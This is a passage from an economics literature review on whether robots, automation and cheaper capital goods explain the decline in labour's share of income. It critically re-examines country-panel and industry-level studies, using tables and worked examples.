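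In high-income countries, the price of investment averages 0.83 and has a coefficient of −13.8, so a fall of 0.1 in the price is associated with a labour share 1.4 points higher. Fu and colleagues included this variable partly because Karabarbounis and Neiman had argued that cheaper capital goods lower the labour share. The estimate has the opposite sign, which is consistent with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, but Fu and colleagues don't comment on it.

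The labour share regression omits both GDP per capita and population, although Fu and colleagues control for population in their productivity and employment regressions. Omitting population may matter because Abeliansky and Prettner (2021, *Population Growth and Automation Density*) found, in a panel of 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, that countries with slower population growth adopt robots faster. If slow population growth also affects the labour share in other ways, for example through spending on health care, the robot coefficient will include part of that effect.

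### Five heavy users of robots

In a more recent panel study, *The Dynamics of Labor Income Share in an Era of Robotic Automation*, Erkişi and Çetin (2025) find that robots lower the labour share in the countries that install the most of them. The panel covers China, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which together installed 79.2% of the world's industrial robots between 2010 and 2023. The study relates the labour share to yearly robot installations, investment in physical capital, the number of researchers, an index of human capital, and trade.

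Erkişi and Çetin found a negative association between robots and the labour share with all four of their estimation methods. A larger number of researchers is associated with a higher labour share. Physical investment is associated with a lower share in three of the methods, and so is trade, which agrees with the export result of Fu and colleagues. Erkişi and Çetin summarise these findings by sign, so their evidence indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

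Agreement between the four methods is weaker support than it seems. Driscoll-Kraay and Arellano-Froot-Rogers are ways of calculating standard errors. The first allows for shocks that hit several countries at once, and the second for errors that persist within a country. Applied to the same regression, both give identical coefficients, so the signs have to agree. Generalised estimating equations average over countries under an assumed pattern of correlation between years. Unless the researcher adds country effects, the estimates also reflect permanent differences between countries, such as those between China and Germany.

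The Arellano-Bond method, the most distinct of the methods, relates changes in the labour share to changes in robots and to the previous change in the share, which it instruments with earlier levels of the share. It suits panels with many countries and few years. Over 14 years, the standard version generates 78 instruments for the lagged labour share alone. When instruments far outnumber countries, the method tends to reproduce the bias it is supposed to remove, unless researchers sharply reduce the number of instruments.

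Five countries are also too few for the usual tests of significance. In the sign-reversing bootstrap, they allow only 32 combinations of signs, and reversing every sign in a combination gives an equally large coefficient. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 6%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level by this test, however strong the relationship.

Another problem is that the regression measures robots by yearly installations, which rise and fall with the business cycle, rather than by the stock, which grows fairly steadily. If a country installs 30,000 robots in a normal year and 20,000 in a recession, when profits fall and the labour share rises from 60% to 61% for a year, the share is highest when installations are lowest. The regression would then show a negative effect even if robots had none. Physical investment also falls in recessions, which could explain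 its negative coefficient.

The choice of countries also limits the comparison. Erkişi and Çetin selected five countries for their heavy robot use, so the panel has no country with few robots to show how the labour share would otherwise have developed. Four of the five are in the high-income group of Fu and colleagues, who found no negative effect in that group. Their estimate barely changed when they left out Japan and South Korea. The two studies cover different years and measure robots differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the negative sign for heavy users needs confirmation from a larger panel that uses robot stocks.

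### Europe before and after 2008

The effect of robots may also depend on the period. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied whether automation erodes tax revenue in 19 European countries. Because taxes depend on what workers and owners earn, they also estimated how robots and information and communication technology (ICT) relate to labour and capital income, using data from 1995 to 2016.

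Until 2007, robots were associated with lower income from both labour and capital. After 2008, they had no effect on either. Until 2007, ICT was associated with lower employment but higher wages and higher total labour income. After 2008, it was associated with higher capital income.

These results don't show whether the labour share rose or fell, because that depends on which income fell by a larger percentage. Suppose labour earns 60 and capital 40, and robots lower labour income by 2%, to 58.8. If capital income also falls by 2%, the labour share stays at 60%. If capital income falls by 5%, to 38, the labour share rises to 60.7%. A fall in both incomes is hard to reconcile with the task model, in which automation cuts costs and raises output. Countries that adopted robots quickly before 2008 may have grown slowly for other reasons, although Hötte and colleagues checked for the influence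 of globalisation and the tax system.

Their finding of no effect after 2008 agrees with the panel of Fu and colleagues, in which nine of the 13 years fall in 2008 or later. If robots affected European incomes mainly in the 1990s and early 2000s, a panel that starts in 2004 would miss most of the effect. Hötte and colleagues suggest that new technology goes through phases, with displacement early on and new jobs later. But the financial crisis began at the same time as their second period, so its effects are hard to separate from those of a later phase, even with their robustness checks. Similarly, according to Cette and colleagues, Almeida and Sequeira found in 2024 that the productivity gains from robots more than halved between the first and second decades of 1993 to 2017.

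In *Robots, ICT and employment*, Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of about 87% between the number of robots per employee a European country had in 1995 and the increase over the next 25 years. Countries such as Italy, France and Sweden started ahead and added the most. A country panel that compares fast and slow adopters therefore largely compares countries that were already industrial leaders in 1995 with those that were not, and their labour shares could have followed different paths for many reasons besides robots.

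Bosone and colleagues study employment by sector, not the labour share, but their results suggest that an average effect can combine opposite effects. In sectors that already had robots in 1995, a large increase in robots was associated with faster employment growth if ICT investment was low and slower growth if it was high.

### How large an effect to expect

Robots may generate too little income for a country panel to detect their effect on the labour share. If machines take over tasks and profits above the cost of capital don't change, the income that workers lose goes mostly to the owners of the machines. For the labour share to fall by one percentage point, robots and the equipment around them would then have to generate income of about 1% of GDP.

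Cette and colleagues provide most of the numbers for a rough estimate of robots' share of GDP. In 2021, Germany had 4.1 robots per million hours worked, the most of their 29 countries. A robot costs between $30,000 and $100,000. Its yearly cost is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate, the depreciation rate and the rate at which robot prices fall. With a price of $100,000, interest of 3%, depreciation of 10% and prices falling by 3% a year, that is $16,000 per robot, or about $66,000 for 4.1 robots. If German workers produce about $70 an hour, they produce $70 million in a million hours, so robots' share of GDP is about 0.1%. The robot is about a third of the cost of a working system, so the share for the whole system is about 0.3%.

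Doubling the robot stock in Germany should therefore lower the labour share by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. In the 13 of 29 countries with fewer than one robot per million hours, the effect should be below 0.1 points. The lagged regression of Fu and colleagues for high-income countries has a standard error of about 0.3 points per doubling, so an effect of the size that theory predicts would be too small to detect in their data.

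The estimate could be too low. Cette and colleagues also calculated robots' contribution to growth from econometric estimates of their effect on productivity, and got a much larger figure. They suspect that the available data undervalue the robot stock, or that robots have improved faster than the price index allows for. Robots may also raise profits, or arrive together with software and other machines that displace workers, in which case a large negative coefficient on robots would reflect automation in general. Still, this arithmetic does not support effects of several points per doubling.

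Estimates of the effect of robots on the labour share are more clearly negative in industry and firm data than in country data. Kim (2025), in *Robots, Labor Income Share and Labor Productivity*, found that robots lower the labour share and raise productivity, both in a panel of industries in several countries and among Korean firms. The table compares the country-level results, with those of Fu and colleagues converted to the effect of doubling the robot stock.

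| Study | Sample | Measure of robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, all countries | 2004–2016, 220 observations (191 lagged) | Log of stock | Labour share +0.4 points per doubling; −0.02 lagged; neither significant |
| Fu and colleagues, high-income | 2004–2016, 196 observations (169 lagged) | Log of stock | +0.5 points, significant at 10%; +0.03 lagged, not significant |
| Fu and colleagues, developing | 2004–2016, 23 observations (19 lagged) | Log of stock | −1.3 points, not significant; −25 lagged, significant at 5% but implausible |
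| Erkişi and Çetin | China, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the US, about 2010–2023 | Yearly installations | Labour share lower with all four methods |
| Hötte and colleagues, early period | 19 European countries, 1995–2007 | Robot diffusion | Labour and capital income both lower; effect on the share unclear |
| Hötte and colleagues, late period | 19 European countries, 2008–2016 | Robot diffusion | No effect on labour or capital income |

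## Evidence from country panels of capital costs and capital deepening

By a rough estimate, robots and the equipment around them earn 0.3% of GDP even in Germany. Capital as a whole earns around 40% of income, so a change in its cost could change the labour share much more. Several economists have therefore examined whether the labour share fell most in the countries where capital got cheaper fastest or grew most.

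### An elasticity from differences between countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, start from the constant-elasticity production function. If technology does not change and firms compete, it implies that

capital's share = a^s × r^(1−s)

where r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, a is capital's weight and s is the elasticity of substitution. When r falls by 10%, capital's share rises by about 2.5% if s is 1.25 and falls by about 5% if s is 0.5.

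No source publishes r for a large group of countries, so Karabarbounis and Neiman used the relative price of investment instead. When prices are steady, r, the yearly cost of a machine, is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. If neither rate changes in the long run, r falls by the same percentage as the price.

They compiled the labour share of companies from national websites, United Nations and OECD files and printed yearbooks. The result covers 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. For countries without company accounts, they scaled up the whole-economy share. They then fitted a trend to each country's labour share and to its price of investment, so each country gives one observation, however many years of data it has. With λ as the labour share, the regression is

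λ/(1−λ) × trend in λ = g + (s − 1) × trend in the price of investment + error

Suppose two countries both start with a labour share of 60%. The price of investment falls by 10% in one and 20% in the other, and the labour share falls by one percentage point more in the second. That point is 1.67% of the initial share. Multiplying 1.67% by λ/(1−λ), which is 1.5, gives 2.5%, and dividing this by the 10-point difference in price declines gives 0.25. Adding one gives an elasticity of 1.25.

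Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated this equation on samples of 47 to 58 countries, using two measures of the labour share and two sources of price data, the Penn World Table and the World Bank. The four estimates range from 1.20 to 1.31, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08, so all are clearly above 1. From these, they chose a value of 1.25.

The relative price of investment goods fell by about 25% worldwide after 1975. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and a capital share of 40%, the labour share should fall by (1.25 − 1) × 25% × 40%, or 2.5 percentage points. The full model in "The Global Decline of the Labor Share" (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) gives 2.6 points. Over the same period, the labour share of the world's companies fell by 5 points, from 64% to 59%. The paper therefore attributes about half of the fall to cheaper capital. It attributes much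 of the rest to higher markups, the margin between prices and costs.

The constant g absorbs any change in the labour share common to all countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore did not fit their elasticity to the worldwide decline they wanted to explain, and they could have found that cheaper capital raised the labour share. But they have to assume that a worldwide fall in the price of capital has the same effect as a fall in one country relative to others.

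### Company accounts, outliers and markups

The estimate depends on using the labour share of companies. When Karabarbounis and Neiman used the share for the whole economy instead, the relationship between the labour share and the price of investment was no longer significant. They regard the company figures as better because no one has to guess what the self-employed earn from their work. That is a good reason to prefer them, but the two measures should still give roughly similar results if cheaper capital drives the national share.

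The estimate also depends on how much weight the regression gives to unusual countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman used robust regression, which reduces the weight of observations far from the fitted line. It gave almost no weight to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Niger. This is defensible in a sample of 58, where one country with bad data can change the slope. But with all countries weighted equally, the correlation between price trends and labour share trends in this sample is only 0.02 using Penn World Table prices and 0.24 using World Bank prices.

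If markups rose most in the countries where capital goods got cheaper fastest, labour shares would fall most there even with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman checked this by estimating capital's share from investment rates and treating the income that went to neither capital nor labour as profit. Their eight elasticities average 1.26 but range from 1.03 to 1.43, and the two lowest come from the full dataset with Penn World Table prices. The range therefore supports an elasticity above 1 less strongly than the average does.

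### The price of a machine and the cost of using it

Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object to using the price of investment as a stand-in for the rental rate of capital, r. The two move together only after prices have been constant for a long time. While prices are falling, a machine is more expensive to use because its owner also bears its loss in value. Cheaper capital also affects interest rates. As the economy grows towards a higher level of consumption, people expect to be richer and are less willing to save, which keeps interest rates high until growth slows.

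The cost of using capital therefore falls more gradually than the price of capital goods, and it can keep falling after the price has stopped. Suppose that over the years covered by a country's data, the price falls by 1%, the cost of using capital falls by 5% and capital's share rises by 0.05%. The correct elasticity is 1 + 0.05/5 = 1.01, but a researcher who uses the price would get 1 + 0.05/1 = 1.05.

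Glover and Short added a term for these effects, calculated from each country's consumption growth. They used the same data as Karabarbounis and Neiman but kept every country with at least 10 years of observations between 1975 and 2010, which gave them 77 to 86 countries. Because the consumption figures contain errors, they used the price of investment as an instrument for the cost of capital. The four estimates are 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00, with an average of 0.973, and none differs significantly from 1.

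With an elasticity of 0.973, cheaper capital would have raised the global labour share by 0.6 percentage points between 1976 and 2010. With an elasticity of 1.027, the average upper bound of the 90% confidence intervals, it would have lowered the share by 0.5 points. The share in the data fell by 8.5 points.

They also changed the method of Karabarbounis and Neiman one feature at a time. The table gives the average elasticity at each stage. The last column uses the formula from the example to show how many points the labour share would change if the cost of capital fell by 25%.

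| Method | Countries included | Average elasticity | Labour share change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman's original | At least 15 years of data | 1.26 | −2.6 |
| Original weights, consumption term added | At least 15 years | 1.11 | −1.1 |
| Consumption term and instrument, no reweighting of outliers | At least 15 years | 1.07 | −0.7 |
| Original method, price only | At least 10 years | 1.01 | −0.1 |
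| Original method, price only | At least 20 years | 0.95 | +0.5 |
| Glover and Short's preferred method | At least 10 years | 0.97 | +0.3 |

Adding the consumption term removes more than half of the elasticity's excess over 1 in the original sample. But the original method, without that term, also gives an elasticity of about 1 once countries with 10 to 14 years of data are included. The term cannot fully explain the difference because, under Glover and Short's formula, omitting it exaggerates the elasticity's distance from 1, by a factor of about 1.8 in their data, but does not move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. So the choice of countries and weights matters as much as the theoretical correction, and someone who rejects their model of saving could still accept that the evidence for an elasticity of 1.25 is fragile.

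Karabarbounis and Neiman could reply that short series are noisy and that errors in the measured price pull the elasticity towards 1. Glover and Short tested this by separating countries with better and worse data. The average estimated elasticity is 1.03 for developed countries and 0.96 for emerging ones, and it is 1.01 when they use only company labour shares. These figures suggest that noise doesn't explain the lack of a large elasticity, although the confidence intervals for developed countries are wide, with some extending to about 1.2. The estimates for countries with at least 20 years of data have standard errors of 0.17 to 0.34, which are too large to settle the question.

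Replacing consumption growth with measured real interest rates lowers the average elasticity to 0.95. Unlike the main estimates, the interest rates do not assume a particular model of how households save. Glover and Short conclude that capital deepening caused by cheaper capital goods cannot explain the global decline in the labour share. For developed countries, an elasticity of 1.1 would still fit most of their estimates, and would imply that a 25% drop in the cost of capital lowers the labour share by about one percentage point. On this evidence, it is hard to defend the claim that cheaper capital goods explain half of the global decline, but a small contribution in rich countries remains possible.

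### The capital-output ratio

Another way to test capital deepening is to relate the labour share to the quantity of capital. Bentolila and Saint-Paul (1999), in *Explaining Movements in the Labor Share*, showed that the labour share should depend only on the capital-output ratio, K/Y, if doubling capital and labour doubles output, technical progress works only by making labour more productive, and workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output. They call this relationship the share-capital schedule.

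Output can be written as K × f(l), where l is productivity-adjusted hours of work per unit of capital. The labour share is then l × f′(l)/f(l), and K/Y is 1/f(l). Both depend only on l, so each value of K/Y goes with one value of the labour share. If the production function has a constant elasticity of substitution, whether the labour share rises or falls with K/Y depends on whether that elasticity is below or above 1.

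Researchers can use the schedule to sort explanations for changes in the labour share. Changes in wages, interest rates or labour productivity move a country along the schedule. A change in the price of imported oil shifts the schedule itself, because oil is another input that firms can substitute for capital or labour. Stronger unions, higher markups or hiring and firing costs move a country off the schedule, because they make pay differ from what an extra hour of work adds to output.

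Bentolila and Saint-Paul found that the labour share varied with the capital-output ratio in 14 industries in 14 OECD countries from 1973 to 1993, but also with the oil price, union bargaining power and the cost of adjusting the workforce. In Germany and the United States, wages, interest rates and labour-augmenting progress explained only a small part of the changes in the gap between wages and what workers would add to output at full employment. The published version (Bentolila and Saint-Paul, 2003) used 13 industries in 12 countries from 1972 to 1993.

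A single trend also describes those decades poorly. In Germany and France the labour share rose until the early 1980s and then fell, while in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain it peaked in the mid-1970s. It rose sharply in Japan and stayed roughly stable in Britain. Steadily cheaper capital alone would not easily explain a share that first rises for a decade. Oil prices and wage bargaining fit such a pattern better.

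*Capital's grabbing hand?* gives capital a larger role. Using data on 20 industries in 25 OECD countries over up to 28 years, it attributes as much as 80% of the fall in the labour share within industries to capital deepening and total factor productivity growth together. This combined figure does not show how much capital deepening contributed on its own. Productivity growth is also an imprecise proxy for technology that replaces labour, and capital deepening includes the machines that firms buy when they automate.

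Reshef and Santoni find that the decline in labour shares reversed after 2007, and that changes within industries account for the reversal. They attribute this to cheaper capital, which skilled workers complement, so firms with more capital needed more skilled labour. In this account, cheaper capital raises the labour share, whereas Karabarbounis and Neiman found that it lowered the share between 1975 and 2012.

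### Cheaper capital and routine jobs

Dao and colleagues allowed the effect of cheaper capital to differ between countries, depending on how many jobs consist of routine tasks. They used 49 countries, 31 advanced and 18 emerging, that had at least 10 years of labour share data between 1991 and 2014. For each one they calculated the average yearly change in the labour share and related it to

- the change in the relative price of investment,
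- the country's routine exposure in the early 1990s,
- the product of the two, and
- changes in trade, financial integration and policy.

A positive coefficient on the product of the price of capital goods and the share of routine jobs means that a fall in the price lowers the labour share more in countries with more routine jobs.

They estimate that a 15% fall in the price of investment, the average in their sample, lowers the labour share by 0.4 percentage points in a country at the 25th percentile of routine exposure and by 1.5 points in a country at the 75th percentile. The coefficient on the interaction between the investment price and routine exposure is about three times its standard error.

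Technology, meaning the price of investment and routine exposure together, accounts for almost half of the fall in the labour share in advanced economies. Global integration contributes about half as much. Dao, Das and Koczan (2019) put technology's share at over half in the published version, *Why is labour receiving a smaller share of global income?* The model correctly predicts a rising labour share in Finland and Norway, which had little routine work, but it fails to predict the modest rise in Britain. The estimated contributions of technology and integration are relative to the regression constant, so they leave out any cause that lowered the labour share equally in all 49 countries.

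Technology played almost no role in emerging economies as a group, for two reasons. The relative price of investment fell by about 7% there between 1993 and 2014, compared with 12% in advanced economies, because computers and machinery make up a smaller part of investment. Workers in emerging economies were also less likely to do routine jobs. But countries differed a great deal. In Brazil the price of investment rose, and this rise and financial integration together explain about half of the increase in the labour share.

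The model fits China and South Africa badly. In China, about 60% of the fall in the labour share came from people and output moving out of farming, where labour's share is high, into industries such as trade and transport. In most other countries the fall took place within industries, which is what the model is designed to explain. For South Africa, the model predicts a rise in the labour share because of a large increase in financial integration, but much of that money went into mining and other extractive industries and did little to raise wages. The result on routine exposure doesn't depend on these two countries, since a regression that gives outliers less weight produces nearly the same coefficient (0.235 instead of 0.247).

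### How well the result holds up

Dao and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways. The table lists the coefficient on the product of price and routine exposure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Observations | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 49 | 0.247 (0.078) |
| Five-year changes, with country and period effects | 154 | 0.207 (0.172) |
| Price of investment, countries with interest rate data | 40 | 0.285 (0.074) |
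| User cost of capital, same countries | 40 | 0.089 (0.054) |
| Labour share adjusted for self-employment | 48 | 0.460 (0.264) |
| Labour share adjusted for depreciation | 49 | 0.322 (0.093) |
| Both adjustments | 48 | 0.570 (0.305) |

The five-year version divides 1992 to 2011 into four periods and treats each country's change in each period as an observation. It can control for each country's own trend, but the changes are more sensitive to recessions. The technology coefficient is similar in size to the main estimate but only 1.2 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large. This is weaker support than Dao and colleagues claim when they say that the five-year version strongly confirms their main findings. They suggest that firms take longer than five years to adjust to new technology. This is plausible, but if so, the five-year version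 cannot provide much confirmation.

The user cost of capital also includes the real interest rate and the depreciation rate, so it is closer than the price alone to what firms pay for capital. When it replaces the price, the coefficient falls to less than a third of the price estimate for the same countries. Dao and colleagues suspect errors in the extra data, especially the depreciation rates. They may be right, but Glover and Short's argument also implies a smaller effect once the measure includes more than the price. This user cost omits the loss in value of existing machines while prices fall, because Dao and colleagues derived it for a steady state.

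Glover and Short re-estimated a simpler version of the IMF analysis, one that relates the labour share to the price of investment without routine exposure. In developed countries, the original coefficient of 0.08 means that a 15% fall in the price lowers the labour share by 1.2 percentage points. With their measure of the cost of capital, the coefficient drops to 0.04, or 0.6 points, and is no longer significant. In emerging economies, the coefficient is slightly negative in both versions. They did not use their measure to test whether the effect depends on routine exposure, which is the most distinctive finding of Dao and colleagues.

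Adjusting the labour share for self-employment almost doubles the coefficient on the product but more than triples its standard error, so it is significant only at the 10% level. With this adjustment, a 15% fall in the price implies a gap of about 2 points between countries with high and low exposure, instead of 1.1. The estimates also imply that cheaper capital raises the labour share where exposure is low. The difference between the two groups is therefore more reliable than the effect on either one. Subtracting depreciation changes little, so the faster depreciation of computers and software does not seem to explain the result.

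### Why cheaper capital is not the same as automation

All the price-based estimates identify the effect of cheaper capital, including offices and lorries, which take no tasks away from workers. Automation can also spread without a fall in the price of investment, for example when programmers find a way to process invoices on computers a firm already owns.

Cheaper computers make it profitable to automate more tasks, which could explain why Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 when most other studies find one below it. They assume that capital's weight, a, does not change with the price of investment. If firms automated more in countries where capital goods got cheaper, a would have risen there, and the resulting fall in the labour share would have biased their estimate of the elasticity upward.

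If the true elasticity is 0.5, a 25% fall in the cost of capital would raise the labour share from 60% to about 65.4%. For the share to fall by the 2.6 points that Karabarbounis and Neiman calculate, automation would have to lower it by about 8 points. They showed that technical progress making capital more productive would not turn a true elasticity below 1 into an estimate above 1 if that progress was fastest where prices fell most. That reasoning does not cover a change in the parameter a, which affects the labour share whatever the elasticity is.

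Data on capital per worker provide a check on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Dao and colleagues report that in advanced economies between 1992 and 2013, a 10% larger fall in the price of investment was associated with about 9% more capital per worker. In emerging economies there was hardly any relationship. If technology does not change and labour's share is 60%, a 10% fall in the cost of capital allows wages to rise by about 7%, so labour becomes about 17% more expensive relative to capital. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital per worker should then rise by about 21%. A rise of 9% implies an elasticity of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 that Gechert and colleagues found for studies that compare countries.

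This calculation is rough, and errors in the price data would make the response of capital look too small. But automation would add to capital per worker, so it can't explain why the response is so weak. If the estimated response is right, cheaper capital on its own would have raised the labour share in advanced economies, and a fall in the labour share in countries with many routine jobs would have to come from machines taking over tasks.

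The finding on routine exposure is the closest these panels come to measuring automation, but it is indirect. Dao and colleagues use American task data to score jobs in every country. Countries with many routine jobs in the early 1990s also tended to be richer and more industrial, and their firms may have had more work to move abroad. The regression controls for trade and participation in global value chains, but it cannot show that computers, rather than some other feature of those economies, made cheaper capital more harmful to the labour share there.

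## Evidence from industries and regions within countries

Industry studies avoid many of the differences between rich and poor economies that complicate national panels. French carmakers and hotels face the same recessions, labour laws, interest rates and currency, so a fixed effect for each country in each year removes anything that moves the labour share equally in all French industries. The sample is also larger, since 19 countries with 28 industries each give 532 long differences instead of 19.

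However, comparing industries misses effects that spread from one to another. Suppose carmaking and social care each produce half of a country's output, and both have a labour share of 60%. Carmakers install robots, and their labour share falls to 56%. Cars become cheaper, and households spend the savings on care. Care homes raise pay to attract staff, and the labour share in care rises to 62%. The labour share is now 6 points lower in carmaking than in care. Because carmaking is half of the economy, the comparison suggests a national fall of 3 points, but the national share has fallen by only 1 point, to 59%. If displaced car workers had instead pushed down pay in care, the comparison would have understated the national fall.

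### Productivity growth in 28 industries

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, estimated these spillovers and the effects within each industry. They used data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, leaving out farming and public administration.

Autor and Salomons measure automation by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. This measure covers machines of every kind, including the warehouse systems and office software that robot counts miss. But it also covers improvements that take no tasks from workers, such as faster cranes, and in the task model these improvements can raise the labour share. The estimates therefore describe the average effect of all productivity growth, and Autor and Salomons acknowledge that they cannot separate the part that comes from automation.

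An industry's own productivity growth is a poor explanatory variable because statisticians use the labour share to calculate it, so an error in the share would affect both sides of the regression. Autor and Salomons instead used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries. For example, productivity growth in the Swedish and Japanese chemical industries helps to predict growth in the German one. In a country panel, year effects would absorb the part of such an average that all countries share, but here that part remains because it differs between industries.

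They related yearly changes in each industry's labour share to this measure in the same year and the five years before. A 2.6% rise in productivity (one standard deviation) lowers the industry's labour share by about 0.55% over five years, for example from 67% to 66.6%. The industry produces about 1.2% more, but its prices fall by more, so its value added in money terms falls by about 0.6%. Total pay falls by about 1%, mostly because the industry employs fewer people.

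Autor and Salomons estimated falls in the labour share of between 0.35% and 0.63% when they gave every country the same weight, left out the self-employed, used five-year changes, or switched to newer data for 2000 to 2015. When they used patents instead of productivity, they found that the labour share fell more in industries with more patents, but with full controls these estimates were at best significant at the 10% level.

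In a comment published with the paper, John Haltiwanger questioned whether industry productivity measures innovation well. In American data, 45% of the 28 industries had negative productivity growth over the whole period. Firms rarely lose technical knowledge, so measurement errors, depleted mines or regulation are more likely causes. Autor and Salomons found a larger effect on the labour share when they set negative values to zero, but Haltiwanger was not convinced by this check because the same problems may distort the positive values.

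### Jobs return, but the labour share does not

Autor and Salomons then added up the effects of four channels through which productivity growth affects the whole economy: the industry's own response, its links with suppliers and customers, final demand, and changes in the relative size of industries. The table shows each channel's cumulative effect over 37 years, with supplier and customer links listed separately.

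| Channel | How it works | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own industry | The industry needs less labour for each unit of output | −8.2% | −5.2% |
| Suppliers' productivity | Cheaper inputs help the industries that buy them to expand | +13.1% | −0.4% |
| Customers' productivity | More productive buyers change what they order | +1.9% | −2.2% |
| Final demand | Higher national income raises spending in all industries | +11.1% | −0.6% |
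| Composition | Industries with falling prices become a smaller part of the economy | – | −1.7% |
| Total | | +17.8% | −10.0% |

Productivity growth cuts jobs in the industries where it happens, but other industries add more than twice as many jobs as are lost. No similar gains offset the fall in the labour share. A 10% fall from the average share of 67% is about 6 percentage points, of which roughly 3.5 come from the industries' own productivity growth.

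The totals make the estimates for other industries look more certain than they are. The estimated effect of suppliers' productivity on their customers' labour share is close to zero, but the top of its 95% confidence interval is high enough to offset the whole loss in the originating industries. The effect of customers' productivity is also statistically insignificant. The data therefore provide no evidence that other industries make up for the loss, but they don't rule it out.

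Autor and Salomons may overestimate the jobs gained through final demand. They relate employment in each industry to growth in the rest of the economy, without year effects. Most industries hire in a boom, whatever its cause, so some of the jobs they attribute to productivity may come from ordinary recoveries.

The composition effect comes from real estate, an industry with a very low labour share that grew relative to the rest of the economy while its measured productivity stagnated or fell. It accounts for a fall of 3.2% in the national labour share, while composition changes in all other industries raised the share by about 1.5%. Rising rents are not automation, and Autor and Salomons accept that the growth of real estate is unlikely to be the result of technological progress. Without real estate, the total predicted fall would be about 7% instead of 10%.

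### The 1970s and the 2000s

The 10% total also depends on the assumption that productivity growth had the same effect in every decade. In the 1970s, the labour share did not fall faster in industries with faster productivity growth. The negative relationship appeared in the 1980s, and Autor and Salomons found no significant change in its strength afterwards. Their estimates therefore suggest a single shift towards technology that replaces labour, rather than an effect that grew each decade.

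The table compares the actual yearly change in the labour share with two predictions. The second allows for a different effect in the 1970s and includes only the own-industry and composition channels.

| Period | Actual change per year | Predicted, same effect in all decades | Predicted, separate effect in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | +0.51% | −0.29% | +0.03% |
| 1980s | −0.46% | −0.37% | −0.20% |
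| 1990s | −0.26% | −0.20% | −0.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.86% | −0.23% | −0.15% |

Allowing a separate effect for the 1970s reduces the fall in the labour share predicted by the same two channels over the whole period from about 7% to about 4%. The smaller figure is roughly a third of the actual fall since 1980. The break between the 1970s and later decades is uncertain, because several countries have no data for the 1970s and the difference between the two estimates is only about twice its standard error.

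Neither version explains why the labour share fell so fast after 2000, as Autor and Salomons acknowledge. Productivity growth slowed from about 1% a year in the 1980s to less than 0.4% in the 2000s, so the predicted fall is small when the actual fall is largest. Housing explains only a small part of the rapid fall, since without real estate the share still fell by 0.64% a year, more than twice as fast as in the 1990s.

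### Robots in 17 countries

Robot counts measure one kind of automation directly, unlike total factor productivity. Graetz and Michaels compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when average robot density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, which was about 2% at the time. In the 2015 version of the study, they also found that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours or the labour share.

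The productivity gain, about 5% over 14 years, looks too large for so few robots. If an hour of work produces $50, 5% of the output of a million hours is $2.5 million. Only 0.9 additional robots would have to generate this sum, or about $2.8 million per robot every year. That is more than nine times the combined price of a $100,000 robot and the equipment around it. Something else must have raised productivity in the industries that bought robots.

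Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work? Pitfalls of industry-level data*, trace the problem to the choice of industries. Nine of the 14 are in manufacturing. The other five (farming, mining, construction, utilities, and education and research) adopted almost no robots. Their density rose by 0.08 robots per million hours, against 2.0 in manufacturing. The original study therefore largely compares manufacturing with these five industries, so anything else that made productivity grow faster in manufacturing would look like an effect of robots.

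Graetz and Michaels also measured adoption by an industry's percentile rank rather than by the number of robots it added. In their 2021 working paper, Bekhtiar and colleagues report that the median industry added 0.087 more robots per million hours than the industry at the 5th percentile, while the industry at the 95th percentile added 7.8 more than the median. The second gap is about 90 times as large as the first, but both count as 45 percentiles in the rank measure.

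When Bekhtiar and colleagues restricted the sample to manufacturing, the coefficient of robots on output per hour fell from 0.66 to 0.02, but it recovered once they controlled for the age of the workforce. With that control, and with the share of replaceable working hours as an instrument, it was 0.62 in manufacturing and 1.20 in all industries. They therefore conclude in the published article that robots raise productivity about half as much as the original study implied, and that the effect on wages turns from positive to negative.

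The working paper also casts doubt on a second instrument that Graetz and Michaels used, the amount of reaching and handling in an industry's jobs. Industries with more of this work should adopt more robots, but within manufacturing they adopted fewer. For 2008 to 2015, Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on productivity in either group of industries.

They did not re-estimate the effect on the labour share. If robots raise output per hour and lower hourly pay, the labour share must fall unless the industry's prices fall enough to offset both changes. The finding that robots left the labour share unchanged is therefore weak evidence about manufacturing, where most of the robots are.

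### Newer studies of robots and patents

Ghodsi, Stehrer and Barišić (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on Wages and Labour Income Shares*, found a different sign for robots using a larger panel of 38 industries in 32 countries from 1996 to 2017. They related each industry's labour share to its patents, robots, and information and communication technology capital, as well as to the technology of its suppliers and buyers at home and abroad. Including foreign suppliers and buyers extends the approach of Autor and Salomons across borders.

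Industries with more patents paid higher wages but had slightly lower labour shares. Ghodsi and colleagues explain that patents protect profits, which firms do not fully pass on to workers. Industries with more robots had higher labour shares, and computers and communication equipment made no significant difference. The robot result contradicts the task model if it is causal, but it could also arise because firms buy robots where labour is expensive. Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that new technologies have generally had a limited effect on wages and labour shares.

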